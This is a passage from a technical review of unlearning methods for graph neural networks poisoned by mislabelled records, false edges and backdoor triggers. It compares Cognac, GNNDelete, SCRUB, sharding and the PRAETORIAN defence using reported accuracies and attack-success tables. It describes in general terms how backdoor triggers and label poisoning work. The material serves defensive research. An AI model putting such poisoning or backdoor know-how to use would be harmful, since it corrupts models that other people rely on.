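These results depend on tuning. Kolipaka and colleagues ran 100 trials for each combination of method, dataset, attack and share of known records, and chose the settings with the best average of the two accuracies on validation data. An operator who has found 5% of the manipulated records may not know which classes are affected, and may not have correct labels for them. Goel and colleagues suggest a measure that requires neither, the average of overall validation accuracy and the share of identified records whose predicted class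 has changed. Cognac's accuracy could well be lower with settings chosen this way.

Cognac also relies on neighbours usually sharing a class, because it pulls affected nodes towards their neighbours. It may do harm on a graph like Roman-Empire, where neighbours usually belong to different classes.

### Delete the label and keep the node

Cognac sometimes did worse when all the manipulated records were identified than when only some were. Kolipaka and colleagues suspected that removing the nodes also removed correct edges, so they tried keeping the mislabelled nodes and their edges in the graph and unlearning only the nodes' features and labels. On Cora, this raised accuracy on the affected classes from 69.3% to 77.2% when they knew all the manipulated nodes, but lowered it from 67.8% to 64.8% when they knew a quarter of them.

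If someone entered the wrong label for Ben, the operator should probably remove the label and leave Ben and his friendships in place. In a privacy deletion, the operator couldn't leave them in place.

### Do weight-editing methods suit poisoned models?

Kolipaka and colleagues also tested GNNDelete, GIF, MEGU, Unlink to Unlearn and SCRUB, a general method that trains the model to move away from its old predictions on the deleted records and stay close to them elsewhere. All five mostly failed to restore accuracy on the affected classes, even when every manipulated record was identified. GNNDelete did reasonably well in some settings but reduced accuracy on the other classes, from 92.5% to 27.7% in a test where a quarter of the Amazon graph's training nodes were manipulated.

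Several of these methods preserve behaviour of the poisoned model that they need to change. MEGU and SCRUB keep predictions on the remaining data close to the poisoned model's, and GNNDelete's neighbourhood loss does the same with representations. Unlink to Unlearn doesn't change the weights, so it can't undo the effect that training on wrong labels had on them. Kolipaka and colleagues don't explain why GIF fails, but it takes one calculated step from the poisoned weights, and the correct weights may be too far away to reach in one step.

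They also tried a hidden trigger, setting certain features of some nodes to 1 and giving those nodes a fixed wrong label. The table shows accuracy on the affected class.

| | Photo | Cora | CS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned model | 33.9 | 25.6 | 0.0 |
| Retraining without the identified nodes | 92.0 | 46.9 | 92.8 |
| GNNDelete | 0.0 | 40.8 | 0.0 |
| MEGU | 17.5 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| SCRUB | 92.7 | 64.1 | 72.1 |
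| Cognac | 91.1 | 78.2 | 93.6 |

Wu, Cao and colleagues claimed that weight-editing methods do not suit poisoned GNNs, and gave GNNDelete, GraphEditor and CEU as examples. These experiments mostly support the claim for GNNDelete, but not for weight editing in general. Cognac, GraphMU and plain fine-tuning on the remaining data also change a trained model's weights, and fine-tuning matched retraining in some tests. The experiments did not include GraphEditor or CEU. On a linear model, GraphEditor arrives at exactly the retrained weights, so it should work about as well as retraining, including the failures when some manipulated records remain.

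Milder tests gave better results. *Graph Unlearning via Embedding Reconstruction* changed the labels of some randomly chosen training nodes to the next class, and unlearning those nodes improved the model. Fan and colleagues added 10% false edges between classes to Cora and then deleted all of them. Link prediction improved with every shard-based and influence-function method and with GNNDelete, but got worse with the other methods that train the model further.

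Unlink to Unlearn keeps the old weights but also improved in the test by Fan and colleagues, so much of the improvement may come from running the model on a cleaner graph. Kolipaka and colleagues confined their manipulation to two classes, which does more damage and is harder to undo.

### Would sharding help?

Kolipaka and colleagues tested no shard-based method, so the answer rests mostly on how sharding works. Goel and colleagues say SISA perpetuates the damage, because retraining a shard model uses any manipulated records left in its shard. With a random split, each shard holds about the same proportion of manipulated records as the whole dataset. If that proportion is enough to damage a model trained on all the data, it is probably enough to damage most of the shard models.

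The situation is better if the manipulated records are concentrated. GraphEraser keeps neighbours together, so fake accounts attached to one community would mostly end up in one shard. In a 20-shard system, the other 19 models would train on few or none of them and could outvote the affected model. The split would also remove many false edges between distant communities before training, even if nobody had noticed them. But the attacker's edges also influence the split, and GraphEraser learns how much weight to give each shard's model from training labels that may be wrong.

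Removing poisoned records scattered across the graph would also mean retraining nearly every shard, and doing so again each time someone finds more. Sharding therefore limits local damage but is little use against widespread manipulation.

### Backdoors that survive retraining

In a backdoor attack, the attacker attaches a few extra nodes, called a trigger, to some training nodes and labels those training nodes with a chosen class. The trained model works normally until the attacker attaches a trigger to another node, which the model then tends to put in the chosen class. Attack success is the share of triggered test nodes from other classes that the model assigns to the chosen class.

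*Trapping Attacker in Dilemma* (Yang, Tang et al., 2026) combines detection and unlearning in a defence called PRAETORIAN. It gives each node two scores. One measures how easily a separate network can reconstruct the node's hidden features from its surroundings, which is easier for triggers with a regular pattern. The other measures how much the predictions for the node's neighbours change when its features are hidden. Across four attacks on four graphs, PRAETORIAN found on average 95% of the victims and 91% of the trigger nodes, and over 98% of its flags were correct. On unattacked graphs, it flagged at most about three nodes on average.

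The defence then trains a new classifier on the graph without the detected nodes. An extra loss term, computed on the poisoned graph, penalises predicting the attacker's class for the detected victims and triggers. The unlearning therefore happens during a new training run and doesn't edit the old model.

Yang, Tang and colleagues compared this with deleting the detected nodes and retraining. The table shows attack success in percent, averaged over the attacks.

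| | Cora | Pubmed | ogbn-arxiv |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete and retrain | 62.4 | 70.4 | 65.5 |
| Also unlearn the victims | 4.7 | 2.8 | 0.0 |
| Also unlearn victims and triggers | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.0 |

With victims and triggers unlearned, accuracy on clean nodes was also 0.9 to 2.1 points higher than after plain retraining.

Missed records can't fully explain why retraining failed. On Cora, the detector found every victim and trigger node for two of the four attacks. The other two succeeded 50% and 98% of the time with no defence. Unless retraining made those two stronger, the overall success rate of 62.4% after retraining means that the two fully detected attacks still succeeded at least about half the time on average.

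The likely reason is that some attackers optimise their triggers to sway predictions, and such triggers can also mislead a model trained without them. The extra loss term would then teach the model to resist triggers as well as make it forget. Measuring attack success on a model trained on the original clean graph would separate the two effects. Without that measurement, the drop from 62.4% to 0.8% is strong evidence that the defence works but weaker evidence of unlearning.

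Incomplete detection also limits the repair. In the hardest case that Yang, Tang and colleagues report in detail, PRAETORIAN found only about a quarter of the victims and trigger nodes, and attack success fell from 53.7% to 18.1%.

Finding the bad records also takes far longer than the repair. On ogbn-arxiv, scoring the nodes took 1,560 seconds, selecting the suspicious ones took 40 and training the new classifier took 16. A faster version cut the detection time to 5% of the original, but detection still took longer than training. An operator therefore gains little from an unlearning method that saves a few seconds over retraining, and more from better detection.

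*Attack by Unlearning* (Zhang, Wang and Wang, 2026) shows that an attacker can use deletion requests to harm a model, so the operator may also need to be wary of these requests.
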